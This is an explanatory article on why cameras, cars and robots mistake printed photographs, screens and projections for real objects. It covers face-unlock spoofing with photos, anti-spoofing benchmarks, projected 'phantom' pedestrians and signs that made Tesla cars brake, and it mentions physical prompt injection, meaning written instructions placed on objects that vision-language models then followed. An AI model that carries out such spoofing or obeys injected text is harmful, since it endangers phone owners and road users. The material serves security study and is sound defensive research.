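# Printed photographs mistaken for real objects by cameras, cars and robots

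## What a camera receives from a printed photograph

A camera records only the light that enters its lens, and a good print at a suitable distance sends in nearly the same light as the object it shows. Software that interprets the image may then detect an object that is not there, and a machine connected to the software may act on that error. Face recognition systems can mistake a portrait of the owner for the owner. Driver-assistance systems can mistake posters and projected figures, which the driving literature calls phantoms, for real objects, and robot arms can mistake pictures for the things they are supposed to pick up.

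Suppose a robot arm is told to fetch a bottle. Its controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Somebody replaces the bottle with a photograph of it, leaned against a box in the same place. The camera image hardly changes. In the network's training recordings, similar pixels came before a successful grasp, so the network may well output the same reaching movement and close the gripper on paper. This can happen even when the camera and the network are working normally, because a single image does not record how far away things are. The PointVLA paper includes a test of this kind, using a VLA that also takes measured three-dimensional positions as input.

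### One image fixes directions but not distances

The simplest model of a camera is a dark box with a pinhole. Light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through the hole and lands on the sensor behind it. If a point lies a distance $Z$ straight ahead of the hole and $X$ to the right, its image lands at

$$x = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

from the centre of the picture, and the same rule with $Y$ gives the height. The constant $f$ is the focal length. When $f$ is in pixels and $X$ and $Z$ are both in centimetres, $x$ comes out in pixels.

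In an image from a camera with a focal length of 640 pixels, a mug 8 cm wide and 60 cm away spans 640 × 8 / 60, or about 85 pixels. A printed mug 4 cm wide and 30 cm away spans 640 × 4 / 30, which is the same number of pixels. So does a mug 80 cm wide on a billboard six metres away. Multiplying the width $X$ and the distance $Z$ by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged, so each pixel gives the direction of the light's source but not its distance.

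A flat print can match a round mug in the position of every visible point, including those on the handle. The mug's outline is 60 cm from the camera and its nearest point is 56 cm away, so the mug has 4 cm of relief (departure from a flat plane), while the paper has none. If a logo on the front of the mug, about 56 cm from the camera, has one edge 1 cm to the right of the centre line, that edge appears 640 × 1 / 56, or 11.4 pixels, from the centre of the image. For a print at 30 cm to put the edge in the same place, the ink has to lie 30 × 1 / 56, or 0.54 cm, from the centre of the printed mug. In general, a point at $(X, Y, Z)$ needs its ink at $(dX/Z,\ dY/Z)$ on a sheet at distance $d$. Nobody has to calculate these positions, because a photograph taken from 60 cm already has the right proportions, since the camera that took it applied the same formula.

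The match is exact at only one camera position, but it degrades slowly as the camera moves straight back. When the print is 40 cm away, the mug shrinks to 64 pixels. A real mug of that apparent size would have its outline at 80 cm and its front at 76 cm, and the edge of its logo would appear 8.4 pixels from the centre. On the print, the edge appears 8.6 pixels from the centre. Very little object-recognition software would detect this difference of a sixth of a pixel.

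Suomalainen, Nilles and LaValle (2019), in *Virtual Reality for Robots*, put the same point in terms that cover any sensor. They describe a sensor as a function $h$ from the state of the world to a reading, $y = h(x)$, and look at the set of all states that produce a given reading:

$$h^{-1}(y) = \{x \in X \mid y = h(x)\}$$

For a proximity sensor that reports only whether a wall is within five centimetres, this set contains every position within five centimetres of a wall. For the camera above, it contains the kitchen with the mug and the kitchen with the print. Their paper is about building displays that use such sets to give a robot a virtual world for testing. In general, the display needs the robot's position as an input so that it can redraw the scene as the robot moves. A printed photograph cannot be redrawn, so it resembles the mug only from one viewpoint and, approximately, from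 other points along the same line of sight.

### What still differs

The geometry covers only where things appear in the image. A real print has other properties that could show that it is a print, and their usefulness depends a good deal on the camera and its position.

The visible edges of a sheet of paper are weak evidence that a mug is only a photograph, since real mugs often stand in front of boxes, monitors and window frames, which also have straight edges. If the camera's image is 640 by 480 pixels, it takes in an area of 30 by 22.5 cm at a distance of 30 cm, so a full-page print on A4 paper, which measures 29.7 by 21 cm, would leave only a thin strip of the real room around it. Somebody could also cut the mug out along its outline, leaving no rectangle.

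Highlights and shadows give better clues. The position of the bright highlight on a glazed mug depends on the lamp and the camera. In a print, the highlight stays where it was when the photograph was taken, and the paper adds its own sheen. The shadows in the picture may also fall in a different direction from those in the room. If the lamp and camera stay fixed, however, a real highlight does not move either, and a photograph taken in the same room would have matching shadows.

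A camera loses the fine detail of a print even at close range. At 30 cm, each pixel of the example camera covers about 0.47 mm of paper. A print at 300 dots per inch has dots 0.085 mm apart, so about thirty of them fall within a single pixel and average out to a smooth colour. One family of detection methods depends on the texture of the print, which the camera can record only if it moves much closer or has many more pixels.

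A print imitates a real object less convincingly from the side, a view that a camera fixed to a wall cannot get. If the camera moves 45 degrees around the print and stays at the same distance, the printed mug narrows to about 60 pixels. The real mug's round body still spans 85, and its handle appears in a different position.

In *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, McCoyd and Wagner (2016) measured how images change when they are shown on a tablet in a low-glare box and filmed with a fixed webcam. They counted seven effects and modelled five: a brighter centre, random noise, blur, weaker contrast in the dark parts and replicated pixels. The noise was small, with a standard deviation of 1.5 of the 256 intensity levels in an 8-bit image. A printed photograph would produce a somewhat different list. A cheap webcam in a dim room also produces blur, noise and poor contrast when it films a real object,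 so finding them in a single low-resolution image is little proof that the camera filmed a picture.

An experiment in the same paper suggests how much damage a recogniser can tolerate. McCoyd and Wagner mixed a digital photograph of a face with other images and tested the results on Viola-Jones, a widely used face detector that compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. It still detected the face when the mixture was up to 45% plain grey, which removes almost half the contrast. It tolerated much less grain, at most 16% of a granite texture or 8% of sand. Such a detector would therefore recognise a face more easily in a faded print than in a coarse one.

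### Why a recogniser outputs "mug"

To train a recogniser, people collect photographs, label them with words, and adjust the network until its outputs match the labels. The network receives only grids of colour values, some of them labelled "mug". A photograph of a printed picture of a mug produces a very similar grid, and training has adjusted the network to output "mug" for such grids. A network could learn to distinguish real mugs from printed ones if the training set contained both and labelled them differently. Whether it does depends on how the annotators had to label pictures inside pictures.

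*The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google collection with 15.4 million boxes drawn around objects of 600 classes. Annotators could mark five attributes on each box, including "Depiction", which applies when the object is "a depiction such as a cartoon, drawing, or statue". They marked it on 5.45% of the training boxes, or roughly 800,000 of 14.6 million. The definition does not mention photographs, so an annotator might or might not apply it to a framed portrait on a wall. The mark is added to the class name and does not replace it. In one of the paper's example images, two busts are marked as depictions of people. A developer who trains a detector on the class names alone therefore trains it to label a marble head as a person. Developers who don't want this can filter on the attribute, at least for cartoons and statues.

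*CityPersons* (2017) is a collection of street scenes for training and testing pedestrian detectors. Its annotators searched each image for "fake humans", including people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections in windows, and marked those areas as ignore regions. By the usual convention in this field, the scoring program skips anything a detector reports inside such a region. This is fair to the detectors, since they were not trained to exclude posters. However, a detector that mistakes every person on a poster for a pedestrian loses no points, so a ranking by score cannot show which detectors have this problem.

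*Wake Vision* (2024), a dataset for very small, low-power devices, makes the finest distinction of the three. For its validation and test images, labellers answered whether the image contained a person. They could also tick one box for a picture of a picture (or a reflection) and another for a depiction such as a sculpture or painting. Three people labelled each image, at ten cents an image. The metadata records the ticks, so a tester can measure a detector's performance separately on pictures of people. Annotators can therefore make this distinction cheaply, but whether a recogniser benefits depends on whoever trains it.

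Detectors can mistake printed people and objects for real ones. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows a detector built on ResNet, a common image-recognition network, that marked the people in an advertisement on a bus as pedestrians. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scene in which a vehicle's perception system mistook the contents of a billboard for objects on the road and triggered an emergency stop. These single scenes don't show how often such errors happen, but the errors are unsurprising because a printed figure can appear the same size as a real person. In the example camera's image, a 1.7 m pedestrian 20 m away is 54 pixels high, and so is a half-size figure on a poster 10 m away. Street advertising also puts pictures of upright, well-lit people of about the right size beside the road, where a pedestrian detector has to look.

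### Presentation attacks and how to count errors

A presentation attack is when somebody deliberately shows a sensor a physical fake to make the system reach a wrong conclusion. A poster on a bus that fools a detector by accident is not an attack. The term comes from biometrics, the recognition of people by face, fingerprint or voice. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives printed photographs, replayed videos and physical masks as examples. A print attack uses a printed photograph, and a replay attack uses a picture or video on a screen. In tests on cars, experimenters have also used projectors.

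Paper, screens and projectors send light to a camera in different ways, so a result for one may not hold for the others. Paper reflects the room's light, so it gets darker when the room does. A screen emits its own light and can show movement. A projector adds light to a surface that already has a colour, so it can only brighten that surface.

Optimised adversarial images and printed commands are related but separate problems. An optimised adversarial image, such as those McCoyd and Wagner later constructed, makes a detector report a face where people see none, whereas a plain photograph of a mug looks like a mug to everybody. Printed commands work through language. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put written instructions on objects in a scene, and models that can read followed them.

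A system that checks for presentation attacks can make two kinds of error, and the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a rate for each. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide presentations, meaning genuine faces or objects, that it rejects as attacks. *Towards Zero-Shot Differential Morphing Attack Detection with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with a related forgery, portraits blended from two people's faces, reports BPCER and a version of APCER adapted to such blends.

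Suppose a test consists of 1,000 genuine presentations, 100 prints and 100 screens. The system rejects 30 of the genuine presentations, so its BPCER is 3%. It accepts 2 of the prints and 18 of the screens, or 20 of 200 attacks, so its overall APCER is 10%. But the APCER is 2% for prints and 18% for screens, so the overall figure describes neither well. A buyer worried about attacks using phone screens needs the 18% figure.

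Most such systems compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so changing the threshold can lower either error rate while raising the other. A system that accepts everything has a BPCER of zero and an APCER of 100%. Many papers therefore also give the mean of the two, the average classification error rate (ACER), which is 6.5% in the example. A system that classifies every input the same way has an ACER of 50%, and one that decides by coin toss has the same ACER on average.

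### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

A detector with a fixed list of classes may have no class for "picture of a mug". A vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and answers in text, can describe a poster as a poster, and its training data contain many posters. One might therefore expect these models not to mistake printed photographs for real objects.

Chen and colleagues tested 18 of them, up to GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of their six categories, "representation confusion", covers exactly this failure: mistaking a photograph or painting of an object for the object. The benchmark has 624 pairs of similar images, spread about evenly over the categories. One image in each pair is misleading and the other is not, and both come with the same four-option question. The score is the relative loss of accuracy,

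$$\text{MVI-Sensitivity} = \frac{|Acc_n - Acc_m|}{Acc_n}$$

where $Acc_n$ is the accuracy on the normal images and $Acc_m$ the accuracy on the misleading ones. Over all six categories, every closed model lost more than 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 42% and the open model Molmo-7B lost 49%. The models coped better with the group of categories that includes representation confusion than with confusions of material. These figures probably overstate the difficulty of an average misleading photograph, because Chen and colleagues first ran two small models over the collection and threw out some of the questions that both got right.

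Newer models still fail on broadly similar scenes. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) collects 904 real photographs in which the appearance of a scene misrepresents its physical state. It sorts them by five causes, including "dimension confusion", in which something blurs the difference between two and three dimensions. On true-or-false questions over the whole set, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-5.5 scored 51%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81%. On planning a short series of actions, which is closer to a robot's situation, the same models scored 44%, 39% and 64%. Scenes with an unusual camera angle were the hardest and scenes with ambiguous boundaries the easiest, so dimension confusion falls between them. Gemini's lead calls for some caution because an earlier Gemini model drafted the questions and graded the longer answers, although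 people checked the drafts.

Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to inspect the image, relate the objects to one another and work out the physical state before answering. GPT-5.5's score rose from 51% to 68% on the true-or-false questions and from 51% to 71% on the open ones. The photographs were the same, so the model had failed to use at least some of the evidence in them under the original prompt. Changing the prompt cannot help with a print that matches the mug pixel for pixel, but it might help with the much more common print that has a visible border and a shadow on the wrong side.

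*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell objects from their reflections when counting. Its 546 photographs contain mirrors and panes of glass but no prints or screens, so the evidence is indirect. The skill is similar, though, because a cat and its reflection are two appearances of one animal. The study put 4,595 questions to 40 models, in groups of about seven on the same image and target, and counted a group as solved only if every answer was right. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved 13.4% of the groups and GPT-6 Astra solved 3.4%, while five people averaged 96%. This scoring rule understates the models' ability, since a model that gets each question right three times out of four, independently, would solve only about 13% of groups of seven. Comparing types of question is more informative. GPT-6 Astra identified the things in an image more reliably than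 it worked out which were real, with a normalised error of 25% when counting appearances and 38% when counting the animals or objects behind them.

The clearest numbers for actual prints and screens concern faces. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues gave 16 open-weight models single images from four standard collections of genuine faces, printed photographs and screen replays. The prompt named both kinds of attack and asked for a score between 0 (definitely an attack) and 1 (definitely genuine). None of the models had been trained for the task. The best, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, had an average ACER of 31.1%, and several stayed near 50%. One of them scored 50.0% on all four collections, which is what a model would get by giving every face the same verdict. The models are small, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, so the result does not show what the largest current systems can do. A model that does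 well on one collection can also do badly on another. InternVL3-8B had an error of 9.2% on CASIA-FASD and 47.3% on Replay-Attack.

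## Photographs held up to face recognition

Attackers try to log in as other people by holding photographs up to face recognition systems, so researchers have looked for ways to detect this. The photographs are easy to get because many people have posted portraits of themselves online. This research produced most of the methods for telling a fake from the real thing, as well as the error rates APCER and BPCER. Some of the methods also work for mugs and road signs, but others work only for people.

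### Laptop logins in 2009

By early 2009, Asus, Lenovo and Toshiba were selling laptops that logged their owners in by webcam face recognition instead of a password. Minh Duc Nguyen of Bkis, a Vietnamese security centre, got past all three makers' software with pictures of the owner (*Your face is NOT your password*, 2009). His team had set each product to its highest security level, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Hack Faces In Biometric Facial Authentication Systems*. He presented the work at the Black Hat DC security conference on 19 February, with a live demonstration on a Lenovo, according to eWeek's *Black Hat Shines Light on Security Vulnerabilities for Lenovo, Apple and Others*.

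Nguyen rated the attack's success on each of the three products but did not give counts of attempts. Without repeated guessing, colour pictures had a high success rate on the Lenovo, a medium one on the Asus and a low one on the Toshiba. With repeated guessing, the rate was high on all three. Lenovo's flaw is also listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where MITRE's *CVE-2009-0655* (2009) describes a login with a "plain image" of the user. It is unclear whether the images were shown on paper or on a screen. Bkav's *Laptop face-recognition tech easy to hack, warns Black Hat researcher* mentions "digitized images", which could mean either.

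Nguyen concluded that nobody could fix the problem and that the makers should remove the feature. He thought the low resolution of the built-in cameras, between 0.3 and 2 megapixels, made the attack easier but was not its main cause. At about 0.3 megapixels, the size of the example camera's 640 by 480 pixel image, the dots of a print merge into smooth colour. Phone cameras have improved much since then, but a photograph still unlocks many phones.

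### Phones that a photograph unlocks

In January 2019 the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond reported that a photo of the owner had unlocked 42 of 110 phones, or 38%, according to The Star's *It's easy to outsmart smartphones on facial recognition, test finds* (2019). In June 2023 the count was 26 of 60, or 43%, according to van der Staak's *Gezichtsherkenning telefoons makkelijk te omzeilen* (2023). The newest count, from July 2026, is 92 of 133, or 69%, according to van der Staak's *Steeds meer telefoons met falende gezichtsherkenning* (2026). It covers phones that Consumentenbond has tested since June 2023 and that shops still sell. These statements mention only "a photo", which may not have been printed.

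The British consumer organisation Which? tests phones' face recognition with a printed photo. The photo unlocked 19 of 48 phones in an early count, according to Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*. By 2026 the total was 133 of the 208 phones tested since October 2022, or 64%, according to Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*.

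The share of phones that fail has gone up, but it is hard to say by how much. On 16 June 2026, three weeks before the Dutch count of 69%, Consumentenbond's *Gezichtsherkenning vaak niet veilig* (2026) put the share at 53% of the tested phones then on sale. The two groups of phones sound almost the same, and their definitions don't explain the 16-point gap. Consumentenbond and Which? also choose which models to test, so a year with more cheap phones would probably raise the share. Their lists overlap (the OnePlus 15 and the Fairphone 6 fail on both), so the British figure is not fully independent support for the Dutch one. The share in the Which? tests was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

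Price is a poor guide to which phones will pass, since the €1,250 Samsung S25 Ultra failed the Dutch test. The phones that pass reliably come from Apple and Google. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face and measures its shape. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 have no such hardware, and Speight credits their success to machine learning applied to an ordinary camera image. These Pixels meet Android's strictest security class, which allows face unlock to approve payments.

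The Pixel result counts against Nguyen's claim that the flaw has no fix, at least for plain printed photos. It is consistent with the geometry of the pinhole camera, because a phone at arm's length can also record fine texture, highlights and small movements. But Google's engineers had an easier problem than a robot's designer, because they had to recognise fakes of only one kind of object, at one typical distance, through a camera they had chosen.

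Most of the phones that a photo can unlock still limit what a thief can do. Fairphone told Which? that Android blocks this weaker class of face unlock in financial apps, and Motorola's phones require a code after a restart or four hours without use. A thief with a photo could still read messages and send emails from the owner's account, which is often enough to reset other passwords.

A phone that passes a photo test has only been shown to reject the photographs the testers tried. Apple's folding iPhone Duo lacks the depth sensor for Face ID, but in November 2026 a test version of its software added unlocking through the ordinary front camera. Engadget's *The iPhone Duo gets face unlock with the latest iOS 27 beta* describes a trial in which a photo of the user did not unlock the phone. Days later, 快科技's *博主实测翻车* (2026), a Chinese news item, described a blogger's video in which a photo did.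 The video is unconfirmed, but both reports could be true. If the software accepted a particular photo once in every five attempts, a tester who tried three times would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no unlock. Neither report gives the number of attempts or the photo's medium, such as paper or a screen. Apple warns users during setup that the feature is less secure than Face ID, and does not allow it for payments.

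### Blinks and other signs of life

Face recognition software can reject a photograph by looking for signs of a living person, such as blinks, changes of expression and mouth movements. Researchers call these liveness cues. The software films the face for a few seconds and rejects it if nothing moves.

Suppose a person blinks at random moments, once every four seconds on average. The chance of ten seconds without a blink is then $e^{-10/4}$, or about 8%. For a plain print the chance is 100%, so ten seconds without a blink raise the odds of a print over a living face about twelvefold. A blink test fails against a video of the owner blinking, or if somebody cuts out the eyes of the print and looks through the holes.

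Challenge-response makes recordings less useful to attackers. The system gives a random instruction, such as to turn the head to the left, and checks that the face follows it in time. With three instructions, each picked from four possible actions, a video recorded in advance has a 1 in 64 chance of matching them all. An attacker who can change the picture during the login could still respond correctly. The method also requires honest users to follow instructions for several seconds.

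These checks do not work on a mug. A real mug stays as still as a printed one, so waiting ten seconds does not help tell them apart. A road sign cannot turn to the left on request. People on the street move and blink, but a car cannot ask a pedestrian 20 metres away to follow instructions. At that distance, the example camera shows the whole person 54 pixels high and would not resolve an eyelid. To test an object, a machine has to move something itself, for example by shifting its camera.

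### The first datasets and the competition of 2017

Researchers need recordings of fakes to train a program that recognises them. The NUAA collection of 2010 contains printed photographs and covers 15 people. In 2011 André Anjos and Sébastien Marcel at the Swiss research institute Idiap released Print-Attack, a public database of photo attacks, with a baseline countermeasure. CASIA-FASD followed in 2012 with more kinds of fake, including bent photographs, cut photographs and videos shown on a screen.

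Programs soon did extremely well on such collections. Several methods made no errors in the first two competitions, in 2011 and 2013, according to Boulkenafet, Komulainen and colleagues in *A Competition on Generalized Software-based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Mobile Scenarios*. But if every fake in a collection comes from the same printer and passes through the same camera, a program can score perfectly just by learning the marks they leave. Other researchers had raised this concern in 2013, and Boulkenafet and colleagues designed the 2017 competition to test it.

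One competition tested programs for detecting fake faces on the OULU-NPU collection, which has 4,950 short videos of 55 people, recorded with the front cameras of six smartphones. The genuine videos come from three sessions with different lighting, and the fakes were made with two printers and two screens. Thirteen teams took part, three of them from companies. All their programs searched the images for differences in colour and texture between a real face and a reproduction, rather than for blinks or mouth movements, which makes the results more relevant to inanimate objects.

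Every test used people who did not appear in the training data, and each of the four protocols also changed other conditions between training and testing. Protocol I changed the lighting and background, Protocol II changed the printer and screen, and Protocol III changed the camera, leaving each of the six phones out of training in turn. Protocol IV changed all of these conditions at once.

The scoring was stricter than a simple average over all attacks. The organisers calculated the APCER separately for prints and screens, then averaged the worse of the two with the BPCER to get the average error (ACER). A system that accepts 2% of prints and 18% of screens and rejects 3% of genuine faces would get an ACER of 10.5%. It would get 6.5% if all attacks were pooled.

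The best entry came from GRADIANT, a Spanish research centre. The table compares its average error with those of the organisers' simple baseline program and the entry from Northwestern Polytechnical University (NWPU) in China.

| Protocol | New in the test | GRADIANT | Baseline | NWPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Lighting and background | 6.9% | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| II | Printer and screen | 2.5% | 14.6% | 19.6% |
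| III | Camera | 3.8% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| IV | All of these | 10.0% | 26.3% | 37.5% |

### Why a good score does not travel

The NWPU entry shows the problem most clearly. Before the final test, each team adjusted its program on a development set with new people but the same phones, printers, screens and lighting as in training. NWPU's error on this set was 0.0% in all four protocols, so new faces alone did not cause errors. When the equipment and lighting also changed, its average error rose to 37.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. GRADIANT's error rose from 1.1% to 10.0%.

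New lighting mostly led programs to reject genuine users. An entry from the Japanese company Fujitsu accepted no fakes in Protocol I but rejected 17.5% of the genuine faces. Boulkenafet and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the genuine videos varied between sessions, while the experimenters filmed all the fakes in one laboratory set-up. New printers and screens mostly led programs to accept fakes. The baseline accepted 1.3% of the prints when it had been trained on both printers, and 22.5% when the prints came from a new printer.

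Some results on individual phones were much worse than the averages over all six. In Protocol IV, the entry from the Brazilian company CPqD accepted 24% of the prints on average, with a standard deviation of 39 points. Six percentages with that average can vary this much only if at least one is above 75%, so the program must have accepted more than three quarters of the prints on at least one phone and very few on others.

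More training data did not solve this. GRADIANT also submitted a version trained on a second collection. In Protocol IV, it rejected only 3.3% of genuine users, compared with 15.0% for the original, but it accepted 27.5% of the attacks shown on screens, while the original accepted none. The organisers judged that no entry in Protocol IV offered a reasonable balance of security and convenience. That protocol tested only 20 genuine videos and 40 attacks for each phone, so small differences between entries mean little, but the rise from the development set to the final test is far too large to be explained by the small samples.

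A phone maker can avoid part of the difficulty by training its face program on images from the camera it will sell, but it can't know the user's lighting or the attacker's printer. The maker of a household robot also knows the camera, but the robot, unlike a face program, will meet objects that nobody recorded for its training.

The uneven scores of InternVL3-8B, one of the vision-language models that Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested, are a recent example. Nobody had trained that model to recognise fakes, so its failure differs slightly from NWPU's. An October 2026 experiment with specialised detectors is closer to the 2017 case.

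### A face reflected in glass

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, tried a kind of fake that, to their knowledge, no earlier collection contained. They borrowed it from the theatre of the 19th century. In the stage trick called Pepper's ghost, the audience looks through a slanted pane of glass at an actor and sees the reflection of a hidden second figure in the same place. In the experiment, a phone camera looked through the glass at one face while the glass reflected another from a tablet. The camera recorded a blend of the two:

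$$I_{\text{captured}} = (1 - R)\, I_{\text{face}} + R\, I_{\text{ghost}}$$

Here $R$ is the share of light that the glass reflects, and the other symbols stand for brightness. Fitzsimmons and Czajka estimate $R$ at about 9%. Their formula gives 5% for a single surface, but the front and back of a pane together reflect about 9%. When both displays are equally bright, the ghost contributes a tenth as much light as the face behind the glass. When the ghost's display is ten times brighter, the two contributions are about equal. The experiment covered this range, so the ghost was never clearly brighter than the other face.

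The "genuine" faces behind the glass were pictures on a laptop screen, not living people, so even a recording without a ghost was already a replay attack in the usual sense. Fitzsimmons and Czajka took 8,482 frames from recordings for 100 identities. They tested the frames on three detectors of presentation attacks, four detectors of blended portraits, and five face matchers, which are programs that compare a face with stored ones.

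At full ghost strength, the three attack detectors accepted between 80% and 95% of the frames as live. Without a ghost, when the frames showed only a face on a laptop, they had accepted between 90% and 95%. The ghost lowered the share for two of them, so it does not explain why the detectors failed. Fitzsimmons and Czajka treat the result without a ghost as a baseline, but it may be the more telling one. They had trained two of the detectors themselves, on collections that include screen replays. How bad the result is depends on the thresholds, which they set so that each detector would reject 1% of genuine faces. If the laptop pictures served as the genuine faces in that step, the high acceptance follows largely from the setting. If living people did, the detectors failed to recognise an ordinary replay attack on an unfamiliar screen, which would be the same failure as in 2017.

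The impersonation results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The highest figure is for a matcher called ArcFace, which mistook the person behind the glass for someone else in 33% of frames. It matched them to the person shown on the tablet in only 7% of frames, and to a third person who appeared in neither picture in 25%. The best rate for the intended target among all five matchers was 9.3%. These figures also come from a loose threshold, at which a matcher accepts 5% of pairs of different people without any attack. At a stricter threshold, where that rate is 1%, ArcFace never produced a match to the intended target, while the most vulnerable matcher did so in 7.3% of frames.

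The detectors of blended portraits missed between 16% and 61% of the frames at thresholds that rejected 3% of genuine faces. Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe the attack as defeating all three kinds of program at once, but report a separate success rate for each. The share of frames that would get past a system using all three is therefore unknown, though it cannot exceed 9.3%, the success rate for the intended target.

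The researchers argue that tests with human subjects would not change their conclusions. That seems doubtful for the attack detectors, which examine texture, colour and shape, because a living face differs from a laptop screen in all three. The researchers also suggest that an attacker could adjust the reflection during a login to answer a challenge, but they did not test this. They also did not test any camera that measures depth directly.

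## Flat images that cars treat as real

A phone unlocks as soon as it accepts a photograph, but in a car several programs process the camera's image before the brakes engage, and any of them could reject a picture. Even so, researchers have made a Tesla slow down for a projected pedestrian and stop for a sign hidden in a television commercial. In the opposite error, a Tesla has driven into a wall painted to look like open road.

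### From image to braking

A detector first marks the people, vehicles and signs in each camera image. A tracker links these marks from one image to the next to remove errors that last only an image or two and estimate how each object is moving. If the car has other sensors, such as radar, sensor fusion combines their readings with the camera's. A planning program then decides whether to brake, steer, warn the driver or do nothing.

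Trackers have to trade reliability against speed. At 30 images a second, a tracker that accepts an object only after it is detected in ten consecutive images takes a third of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres in that time. Requiring more detections would filter out more false ones, but the car would also react later to a child running into the road.

A car that combines a camera with radar needs a rule for when the two disagree. Suppose the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the radar misses 1 in 10, with independent errors. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses only 1 pedestrian in 1,000, but it brakes for every flat image that fools the camera. If both sensors have to agree, a flat image on the road doesn't trigger the brakes, but the car misses about 11 pedestrians in 100.

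Because of these later steps, a detector's error does not always become a driving error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work by Wang and others, which found that attacks making a detector fail more than 70% of the time could still leave a complete driving system's behaviour unchanged. A test of a detector alone is therefore much weaker evidence about driving than a test of a whole car.

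### Projected signs and pedestrians

The first experiments used the Mobileye 630, an add-on kit for ordinary cars. It has a camera behind the windscreen and a small display that warns the driver, but it does not control the brakes. For *MobilBye* (2019), researchers from Ben-Gurion University in Israel mounted a portable projector on a drone and showed the device false traffic signs. In a demonstration on a university street, the drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building as a Renault Captur drove past. The display changed from 30 to 90 km/h, according to the university's *Signs from above*.

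In *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), Nassi, Nassi and colleagues also varied the projected signs to find out what the device checked. It rejected signs with the wrong shape but accepted signs with the wrong colours. This would make sense for a device that has to read signs at night and in bad weather, when colours are unreliable, but it also gives an attacker more freedom.

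In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) also tested a car that can brake by itself, the Tesla Model X, with two generations of onboard computer, HW 2.5 and the newer HW 3. For the first test they closed a road, projected a pedestrian onto it and drove an HW 2.5 car towards the image with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car treated the figure as an obstacle and braked to 14 mph.

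A slowdown of 4 mph is much milder than the full stop for a phantom pedestrian described in Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. But the car still reacted automatically to something that was not there, and sudden braking is dangerous when another car is close behind. The demonstration does not show how often a Tesla would make this mistake.

Projection works only in the dark, because sunlight drowns out the image. The Mobileye 630 gives pedestrian warnings only in daylight, which happens to protect it from projected pedestrians. Its sign recognition also works at night, making it the natural target for a projector.

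### A stop sign in a commercial

The researchers then measured how long a stop sign has to be visible before a Model X recognises it. They put a white screen two metres in front of the car and projected 24 videos onto it at 24 frames a second. In the first video, the sign appeared for one frame (about 42 milliseconds) in every second. Each later video showed it for one more consecutive frame, up to a full second. The sign's timing within each second varied.

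The car recognised every sign that lasted at least ten frames, or 0.42 seconds. If the researchers played each video once, it recognised all 120 appearances, which is solid evidence for a car facing a clean white screen at close range. The Mobileye device needed only an eighth of a second, according to Ben-Gurion University.

In the final demonstration in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) added a stop sign for half a second to the upper left corner of a McDonald's commercial from YouTube. They played the commercial on a 42-inch television on a closed campus road. A Model X with the HW 3 computer approached on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, recognised the sign and stopped. The project's web page, by Nassi and colleagues, gives the sign's duration as 125 milliseconds, but that is the Mobileye threshold, so half a second is more likely to be right.

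A small sign on a screen works for the same reason as a small printed mug. In an image from the example camera, a 20 cm sign on a television 8 metres away spans 16 pixels, the same as a 75 cm stop sign 30 metres away. The researchers also wrote an algorithm that finds the parts of a video people are least likely to look at, so that the driver might not notice a sign placed there. Half a second is still long enough for a person looking at that part of the screen to see the sign.

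The researchers used a television in place of a digital billboard because they did not want to break into a real one. They expect the attack to work on billboards beside highways. That seems plausible, but the demonstration does not prove it, because a highway billboard is further from the lane and cars pass it faster.

### Why the radar did not stop the braking

The Model X had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. Neither could have detected a solid person where the projector's light fell on the road, but the car still braked. Nassi and colleagues believe the car probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and treats an obstacle as real even if only the camera detects it. Under that policy, either sensor in the earlier example could trigger the brakes.

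They inferred this from the car's behaviour, but other designs would produce the same behaviour. The software might compare the two sensors' readings and favour the camera, as they suppose, or it might never use the radar to detect pedestrians at all. To fix the first design, the maker could change how much weight the radar gets, but in the second it would have to build the comparison first.

Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is meant for an attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people do not use it that way. Charlie Miller, then the lead autonomous vehicle security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, said the attacks would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because those cars carry lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The researchers had not tested any such car.

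Miller's argument is convincing for the projected pedestrian but weaker for the stop sign. A real stop sign is a flat metal plate and a television has a flat front, so a distance measurement would find a flat surface in both cases. The measurement could still help by showing that the "sign" on the television is part of a larger rectangle, if the software checks for that.

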